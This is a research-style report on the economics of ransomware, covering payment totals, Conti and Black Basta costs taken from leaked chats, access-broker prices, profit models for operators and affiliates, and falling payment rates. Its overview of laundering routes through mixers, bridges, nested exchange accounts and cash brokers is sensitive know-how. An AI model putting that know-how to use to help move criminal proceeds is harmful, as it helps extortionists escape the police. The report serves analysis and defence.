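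Something similar may have happened in 2025, although only Chainalysis has the data to check. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* instead attributes the higher median to gangs that concentrated on larger victims. But Corsin Camichel, whose company eCrime.ch supplied the count of claimed victims, told Chainalysis that he saw fewer big intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which seems to conflict with that explanation. If he is right, the loss of many small payers explains the higher median better. Bitcoin's price probably had little effect on the median, because groups set their demands in dollars, as a Chainalysis analyst pointed out in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*.

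In 2024 the median had understated a change in the opposite direction. FinCEN's total fell by a third that year, while its median fell by only 11% and the number of incidents by 2%. Most of the decline must have come from the largest payments, whose size doesn't affect the median.

Medians also depend heavily on whose payments are in the sample. FinCEN's median for 2024 was $155,257, twelve times Chainalysis's. FinCEN relies on reports from financial firms, which probably notice and report a large company's ransom more often than a small shop's. Much of the data in Cable and colleagues' collection excludes payments under one bitcoin, and the median payment there was $254,000 and the mean $905,000.

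The number of victims is even less certain than the size of their payments. The 50% rise comes from counting victims on leak sites, where groups mostly name those who haven't paid. When fewer victims pay, more are named there, even if attacks haven't increased.

This effect could be large. In the extreme case, nobody who pays ever appears on a leak site. If Chainalysis's payment rates also applied to all attacks, 100 attacks would have produced 37 listings in 2024 and 72 in 2025, almost twice as many. Listings rose by only 50%, so the number of attacks would have fallen by more than a fifth, and the mean payment would have had to rise by much more than 50% to keep income steady.

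The truth is probably less extreme, because some victims do appear on a site before they pay, as UCSF did. But the listings don't show that criminals attacked 50% more organisations. The incident-response company Arete told Chainalysis that several groups also padded their lists in 2025 by reposting old victims or copying names from other groups' sites.

### What is known about 2026

Nobody seems to have published a total for ransomware payments in 2026 yet, and Chainalysis normally publishes its annual figure early the following year. The security firm Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of 2026, up 6% from 4,381 a year earlier, according to inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reports that the consumer website Comparitech counted 19% more attacks in July than in June.

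The best recent evidence on payments comes from Coveware, which helps organisations respond to attacks. Among its cases in the third quarter of 2026, the median payment rose by 167% to $400,000, while the mean fell by 45% to about $1.03 million. Payments therefore rose or fell depending on the average used. Coveware thinks attackers were asking more from mid-sized organisations, while large ones became less willing to pay millions when their systems still worked.

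Nearly 80% of the cases ended without a payment, so the average attack brought in a little over $200,000, counting the victims who refused. The formula gives a sensible answer only if all three numbers describe the same group of victims, and Coveware's clients are probably bigger than the typical victim and pay more. Multiplying their average by the 2,830 victims that Check Point found on leak sites in the same quarter gives about $580 million in three months, which is hard to believe when Chainalysis found $820 million for the whole of 2025.

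### Ransoms and damage

These totals exclude victims' losses other than the ransom. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production lines in several countries. Chainalysis cites an estimate of £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) for the economic damage, which would make it the costliest cyber incident in British history. That is three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis found worldwide that year.

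Damage on this scale consists of losses such as missed production and repair costs, and none of that money goes to the attackers. Refusing to pay the ransom does not prevent these losses. According to ASIS International, the casino company MGM Resorts paid no ransom after an attack in 2023 and still expected to lose more than $100 million.

Shortland's figure of $75 billion a year in damage is about 90 times the ransoms of 2025, near the top of the range that Weaver guessed. It is much less certain than the ransom total, because the cost of stopped work is harder to trace than a bitcoin payment. A government deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know the damage, but ransomware groups have to live on the ransoms. An attack that ruins a company without producing a payment still takes them weeks of work.

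## What does it cost to run the business and launder the proceeds?

A large ransomware group spends most of its money on people. It spends little on getting into networks because other criminals sell access for a few hundred dollars. The best evidence on costs comes from Conti, which employed many of its attackers. In February 2022 Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian security researcher responded by leaking almost two years of its internal messages. Employees had used the chats to ask for wages and money to pay bills, so the messages are a much better record of Conti's spending than of its income.

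### Conti's payroll

A Conti manager known as Mango sent his boss, Stern, a monthly budget for the teams under him. It allowed $97,447 for a main team of 52 people, $23,347 for 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to find weaknesses) and less for three smaller teams. The total was $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each, according to figures in Gray, Cable and colleagues' *Money Over Morals* (2023). Krebs on Security (2022) also found from the chats that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Conti paid them in bitcoin on the 1st and the 15th.

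This was roughly the going rate for a programmer in Russia, according to Sancho and Fuentes in *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, a study for the security firm Trend Micro. It was low for criminal work. When Conti advertised a $2,000 salary on criminal forums, people replied that it was recruiting galley slaves. Mango defended the pay by saying that good coders could earn $5,000 to $10,000 a month. Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us* gives middle managers an average of $80,000 a year, or about $6,700 a month, which is within that range.

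Low pay and dull work made people leave, and replacing them cost money. Conti had a personnel manager and six recruiters, and spent thousands of dollars a month on access to job-hunting websites. It also hired people without telling them what the business was. When some worked it out and threatened to quit, Conti offered them bonuses to stay. It sometimes dismissed many employees at once after a security breach and then had to recruit again.

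Estimates of Conti's total spending differ more than tenfold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mango's budget | Wages for 81 people | $146,000 |
| Sancho and Fuentes | Wages for regular staff | $165,000 |
| BreachQuest | Salaries and tools, over about a year | $500,000 |
| *Money Over Morals* | Payments to 661 addresses, over about 20 months | $1,560,000 |

The security company BreachQuest based the third estimate on the same chats, Infosecurity Magazine reported. For the fourth, Gray, Cable and colleagues used the surrounding messages to label each Bitcoin address in the chats, then added up the money the addresses had received on the blockchain. Salary addresses had received $21.9 million, expense reimbursement addresses $3.8 million, and addresses used for both $5.4 million.

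Mango managed only some of the staff, which explains part of the gap. Conti had 87 people on salary at the end of July 2021, up from 62 less than two weeks earlier, but Sancho and Fuentes put its whole workforce at about 350. The blockchain total probably also includes shares of ransoms, since an address that someone gave for their salary could receive other payments too. Addresses claimed by one senior member, Tramp, had taken in $1.2 million, more than 50 years' pay for an ordinary Conti programmer.

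The estimates agree more closely on the share of spending that went to wages. Trend Micro's *Wages Dominate Cybercrime Groups Operating Expenses* (2023) puts wages at 80% of a typical large group's running costs. The blockchain figures give a share between 70% and 88%, depending on how much of the mixed $5.4 million was salary. Conti also rented two offices for $26,000 a month, enough to pay 14 more employees. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* likens the group to an ordinary tech start-up.

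Senior people cost more but took some of the risk. In April 2022 former Conti members started Black Basta, which Tramp led under the name gg. Its chats also leaked, in 2025, and Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025) matched them to Bitcoin payments. A negotiator called tinker probably received a salary plus 1% of each ransom. A programmer called yy seems to have had no salary, but got $132,703 from one ransom of $1.3 million. At the bottom, callers phoned victims to frighten them and got $5 each time somebody picked up and talked. Paying senior staff by results costs the group less in a month without ransoms, but leaves it with less of a big ransom. When a victim paid almost $6 million in May 2024, gg passed on about 40% to the others involved.

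### Software and servers

Criminals sometimes pay extra because a lawful supplier would refuse to serve them. Conti wanted Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security that its maker sold only to customers it had vetted. The licence cost $30,000, and Conti paid a legitimate company another $30,000 to buy it secretly on the group's behalf.

Krebs on Security found several other regular expenses. Conti spent several thousand dollars a month on antivirus and security products, partly to protect its own computers and partly to check whether those products would detect its malware. It had to keep testing because Microsoft updated the antivirus program built into Windows about every four hours. The group also used business databases to look up victims' revenue and insurance. One member claimed to know a journalist who would put pressure on victims in exchange for 5% of the ransom.

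The most advanced tools can cost much more. Somebody offered Black Basta a private *loader*, a program that installs other malware without being noticed, for $84,000 a month, or about $1 million a year, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*. The monthly fee is more than half of Mango's monthly wage budget. Conti employed its own reverse engineers to look for weaknesses in common products. It paid them an average of less than $1,500 a month each, which made them a cheap source of exploits if they found any.

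Servers are a smaller expense. Ordinary hosting companies remove criminal customers when somebody complains, so ransomware groups use *bulletproof* hosts, which ignore complaints or charge customers extra when they receive them. MaxiDed, a bulletproof host whose servers Dutch police seized in 2018, left detailed accounts. It took in $3.4 million over seven years and made a profit of $679,741 before wages, offices and equipment. Employing six people for those seven years at $1,000 a month each, the pay that Sancho and Fuentes assume, would have used up about three quarters of that profit. MaxiDed once suspended a customer's server after complaints and demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to switch it back on, which the customer called steep.

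Missing a payment can cost more than the bill. Several times a week, Conti employees complained in the chats about overdue invoices for servers and domain names. In September 2020 an employee called Carter told Stern that they had forgotten to pay for a domain and had probably lost control of the hacked computers that relied on it, any of which might have led to a ransom. Fourteen months later Carter was still asking for money, this time $960 for renewals due in two weeks.

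### The price of a way in

Access brokers received at least $14 million in traced cryptocurrency payments in 2025, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026) puts the 2020 figure at around $1 million, though better tracing may explain part of the rise. Victims paid about 58 times as much in ransoms in 2025 as brokers received, which Chainalysis takes to suggest a substantial return on the money spent on access.

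The ratio is a poor measure of profit, mainly because it counts only the price of access and leaves out the cost of the rest of the attack. Ransomware groups also didn't spend the whole $14 million, since some buyers want access for spying or fraud and brokers buy from one another. The groups also break into many networks themselves instead of buying access.

The average price of access to a hacked network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets. It attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a large supply of passwords collected by *infostealers*, malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. But much of the access for sale is hard to use. Access that gives control of a large company's whole network is still expensive, so the average understates what an ambitious attacker has to pay.

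A broker can also ask for a share of the ransom instead of a fixed price. Dark Reading reports a usual share of 20% to 30% at Conti. The attacker then owes the broker nothing if the victim refuses to pay, but owes $200,000 on a $1 million ransom at a 20% share. A broker therefore has reason to offer these terms only for access to companies that are likely to pay, and to sell the rest for cash.

### From ransom to spendable money

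In one case that Gray, Cable and colleagues traced, 22 bitcoins went from Gemini, an American exchange, to a ransom address. The recipient immediately split them 25% to 75%, as operators and affiliates do. One bitcoin eventually reached an address that appears in the Conti chats. Other coins went to criminal services, including Garantex, an exchange the United States had sanctioned.

Ransom money usually passes through several wallets that the criminals control before it reaches an exchange. A new wallet is free, and moving coins into it costs only a small network fee. But the public ledger records every transfer, so extra wallets mainly slow investigators down.

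A *mixer* hides the trail better by pooling coins from many customers and paying each of them out of the pool, which makes it hard to match deposits to withdrawals. In January 2024 yy asked gg to put one bitcoin, worth about $43,000, through a mixer. A clean bitcoin came back the next day from an address that Analyst1 attributes to gg. The mixer may have hidden where the coin came from, but after the leak anyone could connect gg to yy.

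Criminals also swap bitcoin for a coin on a different blockchain, often through a service called a *bridge*. An investigator then has to match a sum that disappears from one ledger with a sum that appears on another. Gray, Cable and colleagues followed $14.4 million in ransom money to one such service, Ren. TRM Labs has since seen ransomware groups move from mixers to bridges, and it considers bridges easier to trace than the criminals think.

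Most of the money eventually reaches an exchange, where people sell cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The same study traced $17.9 million in ransoms to the exchange Huobi and $12.6 million to Binance. Both check their customers' identities, but some brokers get around this by opening an account at a large exchange and trading there for clients whose identities the exchange never checks. Suex, a broker now under American sanctions, operated this way at both Huobi and Binance.

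Many Conti members seem to have made little effort to launder their earnings. The addresses in the chats sent $4.3 million to Gemini, an exchange that is regulated in the United States and would have to identify its customers. Conti paid its staff in bitcoin and left them to cash it in. This saved the group part of the cost of laundering, but careless employees left a trail that the police could follow.

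Criminals can also use a cash broker for the last step, exchanging cryptocurrency for banknotes. Larger networks now offer the whole laundering process as a service. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion in cryptocurrency that criminals laundered that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) describes vendors who sold laundering through Huione, an online marketplace. Ransomware's $820 million is 1% of the $82 billion, so its launderers can use services that exist mainly for other crimes, and one gang's arrest won't put those services out of business.

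### Fees and losses

There are few reliable figures for what launderers charge ransomware groups, but Black Basta's chats include one example. In November 2023 a member called timber wanted 12 million roubles in cash and sent gg 3.4 bitcoins, worth $128,261. Gg exchanged them along with other people's coins, probably through an illegal broker who kept a percentage. Timber was to receive nearly 12 million roubles, worth roughly $135,000 at the exchange rate of the time, around 89 roubles to the dollar. Bitcoin's price moves enough in a day to hide a fee of a few per cent, but a fee of 20% would be obvious. This was a single favour between colleagues in Moscow, and a stranger might have paid more.

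A fee is only one way to lose money. The police may seize the coins, an exchange may freeze them, or a mixer may simply keep them. Leaving out changes in price, the average result is

**money kept = money laundered × (1 − fee) × (1 − share seized or stolen)**

Suppose a group launders $100,000, pays a 10% fee and loses an average of 10% of the rest during the process. It keeps $81,000 on average. If it also waits several months for attention to fade and bitcoin falls by 10% in that time, it is left with $72,900. The price could just as well rise, so waiting adds more risk than cost, unless the group needs the money for wages.

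A group can plan for fees, but a seizure can empty a wallet at once. Spreading coins across many wallets limits the loss but creates more work and more keys to protect. Police seized 200 cryptocurrency accounts when they raided LockBit's infrastructure in February 2024, according to Gray and colleagues' study of the group.

### Sanctions on exchanges and hosts

American sanctions forbid Americans to deal with a named person or company, and foreign firms that keep dealing with the target risk losing access to the American market. After the sanctions on Garantex, large exchanges therefore had good reason to refuse coins from it. A launderer who used Garantex had to add another step, such as a bridge, and pay for it. But sanctions do much less against a broker who hands over roubles in Moscow and never needs an American customer or bank.

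In 2025 governments targeted companies that host criminals' servers. They sanctioned Zservers, which LockBit had used, in February and Aeza in July, and also sanctioned Media Land. These hosts depend on larger companies for network connections, and those companies may drop a sanctioned customer. The host then has to move its clients and may charge them for it. MaxiDed, an earlier host, charged customers to reinstall a server after a supplier took it down. The Record reports that several people have gone to prison for running such services, a risk that gives hosts reason to charge more.

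Chainalysis concludes that the 2025 measures raised criminals' costs without causing a drastic fall in attacks. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published what ransomware groups paid for hosting before and after the sanctions. A small host may also recover quickly, and Sancho and Fuentes reported that only two people were thought to run Media Land, which is better known to criminals as Yalishanda.

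### An operator's year

The figures below are for a hypothetical operator with an average share of the 2025 market. Chainalysis mentions counts of up to 85 active groups, and dividing $820 million in ransoms by 85 gives about $9.65 million per group.

| Operator | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms paid by victims | $9,650,000 | Sourced: market total and number of groups |
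| Commission (20%) | $1,930,000 | Sourced: usual rate |
| Pay for 20 staff | −$480,000 | Sourced: $2,000 a month at Conti. Assumed: number of staff |
| Security products | −$42,000 | Sourced: several thousand a month at Conti. Assumed: exact sum |
| Business databases | −$20,000 | Sourced: Sancho and Fuentes' estimate for two subscriptions |
| Servers and domains | −$120,000 | Assumed |
| Laundering (10%) | −$193,000 | Assumed |
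| **Profit** | **$1,075,000** | |

A profit of 56% of income would be high for most lawful businesses, but it depends heavily on the size of the staff. Conti's payroll of $165,000 a month comes to $1.98 million a year, more than this operator's entire commission. Only a group with far more than the average market share could afford a payroll the size of Conti's, and most groups have less than the average because a few large ones take much of the money.

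By this account, sanctions would cut profit by 11% if they doubled the price of hosting and by 18% if they doubled the laundering fee. Neither increase would close the business. Sanctions on hosts probably do more damage when a server goes offline in the middle of a negotiation, or when a group loses its hacked computers, as Conti did.

### An affiliate's year

The second account is for two people who attack 20 organisations a year using somebody else's ransomware. They buy access 40 times because half of the purchases turn out to be useless. The account assumes that 28% of victims pay, which is Chainalysis's rate for 2025, so the pair collect 5.6 ransoms in an average year, each for the median payment of $59,556.

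| Affiliate team | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms paid by victims | $333,500 | Sourced: payment rate and median. Assumed: 20 attacks |
| Share kept (80%) | $266,800 | Sourced: usual rate |
| Access | −$26,800 | Sourced: average price of $671 in 2025. Assumed: 40 purchases |
| Entry fee | −$800 | Sourced: LockBit's $777 |
| Servers and software | −$12,000 | Assumed |
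| Laundering (10%) | −$26,700 | Assumed |
| **Cash left** | **$200,500** | |
| Two people's time | −$48,000 | Sourced: $2,000 a month at Conti. Assumed: full-time work |
| **Profit after paying themselves** | **$152,500** | |

Chapman gives the average access price for 2025. Each team member is left with about $100,000 in cash, around four times a Conti programmer's salary. FinCEN received reports of 4,194 ransomware incidents between 2022 and 2024, with payments of more than $2.1 billion, or about $500,000 per incident. A single ransom that large would leave the team with $360,000 after commission and laundering. Affiliates may put up with long periods of poor income because they hope for a payment like this.

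### When each loses money

After the police raid, the success rate of LockBit's affiliates fell from 54% to 11.5%, well below 28%. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they prepared ransomware for 156 companies and collected 18 ransoms. The next table shows each business's yearly profit at different success rates and laundering fees. It keeps the number of attacks, the size of the ransoms and all other costs the same, and counts the affiliates' own time as a cost.

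| Victims who pay | Laundering fee | Operator's profit | Affiliate team's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 10% | $1,075,000 | $152,500 |
| 28% | 30% | $689,000 | $99,200 |
| 28% | 50% | $303,000 | $45,800 |
| 20% | 10% | $579,000 | $83,900 |
| 20% | 30% | $303,000 | $45,800 |
| 20% | 50% | $27,000 | $7,700 |
| 11.5% | 10% | $51,000 | $11,000 |
| 11.5% | 30% | −$107,000 | −$10,900 |
| 11.5% | 50% | −$266,000 | −$32,800 |

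With a 10% laundering fee, the operator breaks even when 10.7% of victims pay and the affiliates when 10.2% do. The assumptions happen to put these figures close together. As long as 28% of victims pay, both businesses survive even if the launderer takes half the money. The payment rate matters more than the fee because the attackers lose the whole cost of an attack when a victim refuses to pay, but they pay a launderer only when they receive a ransom.

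The operator and the affiliates would respond to losses differently. An operator with LockBit's success rate could save $240,000 a year by dismissing half of its 20 employees. The affiliates have no staff to dismiss, but they can carry on for longer if they accept less for their time. If they leave out the $48,000 for their own labour, they break even when only 4.6% of victims pay. An affiliate with no better job might well continue at that point, so ransomware can continue long after it stops providing a good living.

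Small teams also depend on luck. If 11.5% of victims pay and each decides independently, a team that attacks 20 organisations a year has a 9% chance of collecting nothing all year. Over four months, with seven attacks, the chance is more than 40%. An operator with many affiliates is hardly affected by such gaps in income because the affiliates' results average out.

### Costs that the accounts leave out

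Claims that ransomware has very high margins often compare a group's costs with everything its victims paid, including the attackers' shares. Conti took at least $180 million from victims in 2021, by Chainalysis's count, but in the ransoms that Gray, Cable and colleagues could see being divided, it most often kept 20%. At that rate, its own income would have been $36 million. Its payroll of $165,000 a month would have been 5.5% of that, rather than about 1% of the full $180 million. Conti would still have been a very good business, if the payroll figure is even roughly complete.

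The blockchain evidence for Conti gives a much less certain margin. Gray, Cable and colleagues found $77.9 million in ransoms and $31.2 million in expenses, which looks like a margin of 60%. But if Conti had kept only a fifth of those ransoms, it would have had $15.6 million to cover $31.2 million in expenses, and it clearly did not operate at a loss on that scale for almost two years. The researchers must have missed many ransoms, or a good part of the "salaries" was really a division of the profits.

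Operators also look more profitable than the trade as a whole because affiliates, who receive no wages, bear the cost of failed attacks. Of the 75 user accounts in the leaked LockBit panel, 54 created ransomware and 35 negotiated with a victim. Only 18 ransoms were paid in those four months, so at least 57 accounts earned nothing from ransoms.

It is harder to put a dollar value on time in prison. For Goldberg and Martin, the American affiliates of BlackCat, an even share of the one ransom they collected works out to $80,000 for each year of their sentences, which is less than an experienced security specialist in the United States can earn lawfully in a year.

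The danger is much smaller for an affiliate in Russia, but it may be enough to cancel a small profit. At LockBit's success rate, each of the two imaginary affiliates makes about $5,500 a year more than a Conti salary. If a four-year sentence costs each of them only the $96,000 they would have earned in that time, a 6% chance of prison each year is enough to offset the gain, even if they put no value on their freedom.

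Some criminals pay to reduce this risk. Gg boasted that he had long paid off officers of the FSB and the GRU, Russia's domestic security and military intelligence services. He did not say how much, and nobody has confirmed the claim. Armenian authorities arrested a man in June 2024 whom researchers believe to be gg, and he was back in Moscow two days later. Gg then advised a colleague not to travel.

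## Why are fewer victims paying?

Around 85% of ransomware attacks ended in a payment in 2019, according to a Coveware figure cited in Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that Coveware's rate was 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record.

Coveware has some of the best data on this question, but it has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells incident response and belongs to Veeam, which makes backup software. It also advises clients to start by assuming they won't pay, so its payment rate partly reflects how often they take that advice.

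### The victim's calculation

Where the law allows payment, a company that cares only about money should pay if

**expected loss avoided > ransom + legal costs + expected cost of repeat extortion**

The left side includes only losses that payment would prevent, so it excludes a week of production that is lost whether or not the victim pays. The last item matters because victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again, as outside experts told The Record.

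Suppose a manufacturer loses $200,000 for each day its systems are down. The attackers will accept $769,000, the median payment in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware. The other figures in this example are invented. The company expects to spend $100,000 on lawyers, puts the expected cost of repeat extortion at $150,000, and thinks the decryptor has a 90% chance of working.

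| | No usable backups | Usable backups |
|---|---|---|
| Days to recover without paying | 20 | 9 |
| Days to recover with a decryptor | 8 | 8 |
| Expected loss avoided | $2,160,000 | $180,000 |
| Total cost of paying | $1,019,000 | $1,019,000 |
| **Expected gain from paying** | **$1,141,000** | **−$839,000** |

Stolen data can make paying worthwhile even for the company with backups. Suppose publication of its files would cost it another $3 million. Paying would then make sense if it cut the chance of publication by at least 28 percentage points. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, similarly tells boards to ask whether payment changes the probability, timing or severity of future harm.

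### Paying for a promise

Victims can't test a promise to delete stolen data, before or after paying, the way they can test a decryptor. Any proof the attacker sends shows at most that one copy is gone, and the operator, the affiliate and the access broker may each have another.

Many advisers used to recommend paying LockBit because they expected it to keep its word for the sake of its reputation. When police got into its systems in February 2024, they found that LockBit had kept data it had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) points out that the advice had seemed reasonable because data rarely became public after a payment.

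Paying may not protect a victim even if the extortionist means to delete the data. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole records from Klue, a market-intelligence company that held them for many other businesses. Someone reportedly paid a ransom, and Klue told its customers that Icarus said it was taking steps to delete the data. Then a second group, which had apparently hacked Icarus, posted some of the data and demanded another payment.

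### Four payment rates

Nobody has a complete list of ransomware victims, so each source calculates its payment rate from a different group.

| Source | Victims counted | Latest rate | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Based partly on victims claimed on leak sites | 28% (2025) | about 63% (2024) |
| Coveware | Its own cases | 19% (second quarter of 2026) | 36% (second quarter of 2024) |
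| S-RM | Its own cases | 24% (2025) | 14% (2024) |
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% (2026) | 56% (2024) |

Chainalysis's rate fell slowly from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. It then more than halved in 2025. Victims probably didn't change their behaviour that suddenly, because Coveware's quarterly rates fell much more gently, from an average of 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. Some groups padded their leak sites in 2025, which would lower Chainalysis's rate even if victims behaved as before. The rate should rise as Chainalysis traces more payments.

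Sophos's 48% leaves out the 44% of attacks in which the criminals encrypted nothing, so it looks far too high beside the other figures. Across all the organisations in the survey, about 27% paid to recover encrypted data, down from 39% by the same calculation for the 2024 survey. A little over half of that drop came from attackers encrypting files less often, and the rest from victims refusing to pay more often.

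By Sophos's measure, however, victims pay more readily now than they did in its 2020 survey, when only 26% of organisations with encrypted data paid. The survey relies on managers' accounts of their own companies and covers only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Still, it is a reason to doubt that refusal has spread evenly among all kinds of victims.

The payment rate also rose at S-RM, another company that responds to attacks, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). S-RM's rate for 2025 matches Coveware's average for that year, although S-RM's was rising while Coveware's was falling. A response company's clients change from year to year, so a rise or fall at one company is weak evidence about victims in general.

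### Cl0p's five campaigns

Cl0p is a better comparison because the group has carried out much the same kind of mass data theft five times. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid.

| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
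| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | Unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest, no figure given | Unknown |

These estimates come only from Coveware's own cases, so Cl0p may have collected something from the Cleo victims. If 2.5% of MOVEit victims paid, that campaign would have produced about twice as many paying victims as either of the first two, so Coveware's numbers don't quite support its claim that the economics got worse with each campaign. The number of payers probably fell only after MOVEit.

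Cl0p's poor results in the MOVEit and Cleo campaigns have simple explanations. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive. Neither explanation fits the Oracle campaign, where most victims couldn't tell what they had lost and the data was often sensitive. In 2021 those conditions would have made them likely to pay, but most refused even to talk to Cl0p. This is the best evidence that companies have changed their minds about paying for stolen data.

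### The law firms that paid millions

The Silent Ransom Group, also called Luna Moth, is a data-theft gang that mostly targets American law firms. Its members phone employees while posing as IT support, or send recruits into the office to copy files onto a flash drive. Thousands of the gang's chat messages leaked in October 2026, and Martin (2026) examined them in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*.

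The group tracked its victims like sales leads, in stages called "chat", "offer", "contract" and finally "gold". One victim first offered $100,000, which the group mocked as "missing a zero". The last figure recorded for that victim was $6 million.

The archive lists about 50 organisations and roughly $200 million in settlements. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of $7.7 million each. These are the criminals' own figures. Chainalysis linked some of the cryptocurrency addresses to known extortions by the group but would not confirm the total.

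Payments of this size are believable because the trade publication The Insurer had already reported some. It found that three firms had paid the group at least $46 million since May, according to Antipov's *Ни денег, ни гарантий* (2026). One of them, Weil, reportedly paid $18 million to $20 million within three days. Weil has not said whether it paid, according to Legal Cheek's *Weil reportedly pays up to $20 million after hackers steal client data* (2026).

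If the counts are right, more than half of the organisations in the archive paid, compared with only 15% of Coveware's clients that were victims of pure data theft in the second quarter of 2026. The archive may leave out firms that never answered, which would overstate the group's success. But law firms also have an unusual amount to lose, because clients pay them to keep secrets. If publication would cost a firm $500 million in business, a $10 million ransom is worth paying if it cuts the chance of publication by more than two percentage points.

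Some victims knew that paying guaranteed little. One firm's representative told the group that the firm's executives had authorised $1 million, but asked for proof that every copy of the data would be destroyed, citing LockBit's broken promises.

Coveware concluded in its October report that paying for silence fails, because the leaked chats exposed victims that had done so. The report opened with a letter warning senior partners at law firms, who are also potential Coveware customers, that most of the 100 largest American firms would eventually be affected. The leak did not publish the stolen files, so some firms may still have got what mattered most to them, but those that wanted to keep the attack secret did not.

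### Why victims refuse

Better backups are decisive in the manufacturer's case, but they explain the wider decline in payments less well. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 66% of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier but below the 73% recorded in 2022. In S-RM's cases, 69% of victims had mostly viable means of restoring their systems in the same year that the payment rate rose.

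The move towards data theft probably matters more. Victims of theft alone pay less often, so as their share of cases grows, the overall payment rate falls even if victims of each kind of attack are as willing to pay as before. Attackers used encryption in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years, according to Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt*. Coveware's cases fit this pattern. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share in which attackers encrypted files or disrupted systems fell from 58% to 42%, and the payment rate fell from 23% to 19%.

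Experience and legal advice are hard to separate as reasons, because lawyers pass on what happened to earlier victims. Lawyers now tell companies that paying doesn't remove the duty to notify regulators and does little to prevent lawsuits, so it avoids less of the loss than victims once thought.

Weaker attackers may also be one reason fewer victims pay. Chainalysis mentions VolkLocker, ransomware with a flaw that let some victims decrypt their files for free. People working alone or in very small groups made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and they have no record of keeping their promises to victims who pay. But their share fell to 6% in the next quarter while the payment rate rose only slightly, so these small operators can't account for much of the decline.

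### Does insurance keep the ransoms coming?

Critics of ransom insurance argue that it makes paying too easy. WilmerHale, another of the three law firms, reportedly paid at least $18 million, of which its insurer CNA covered $10 million. A lawyer who advises on data breaches said in Bloomberg Government's *Lewis Brisbois Cyberattack Shows Shift in Big Law Threat* that some groups look for a firm's insurance policy and demand the maximum it will pay. At least one insurer announced in 2021 that it would stop selling policies in France that reimburse ransoms, partly because it feared they emboldened hackers, according to Nixon Peabody's *Insurers adapt to deal with the other pandemic* (2021).

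*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), written for the insurance-industry body the Geneva Association, argues that insurers make their customers harder to attack. An adviser at the risk-modelling firm CyberCube told Cybersecurity Dive that companies with weak security can expect closer scrutiny and narrower cover. Insurers also react when claims rise. After the law-firm ransoms, they raised renewal prices for law firms by 10–20%, and at least one insurer stopped accepting new law-firm customers.

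Insurance's effect on payment should depend on what else the policy covers. If the manufacturer's insurer covers both the ransom and the lost production, it bears the loss either way and has a strong reason to refuse when backups work. A law firm's reputation is much harder to insure, so cover for the ransom makes paying cheaper but leaves the firm with most of the damage from refusing. Insurance therefore probably does most to sustain payments in cases like the Silent Ransom Group's. It clearly hasn't kept the overall payment rate up, but measuring its effect would require comparing similar victims with and without cover.

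### How groups have responded

Some groups demand smaller ransoms and attack more often. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that Akira used this approach against mid-sized companies and got paid more often than average. In Sophos's surveys, the median demand fell from $2 million in 2024 to $698,000 in 2026.

Other gangs try to frighten victims into paying. Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters threatens executives and their families, and "swats" them by making false emergency calls that send armed police to their homes. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that some victims seemed to be paying partly to make this stop. An expert on the gang advised victims to say only that they won't pay, because further contact encourages the harassment.

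Groups have also tried to buy access from employees. In 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, later raised to 25%, for access through his work computer.

Coveware expects some groups to go back to encryption, which gives victims a stronger reason to pay. Sophos's surveys may show the start of this shift. The share of attacks in which criminals encrypted data rose from 50% in its 2025 survey to 56% in 2026, although the share in Coveware's own cases was still falling that spring.

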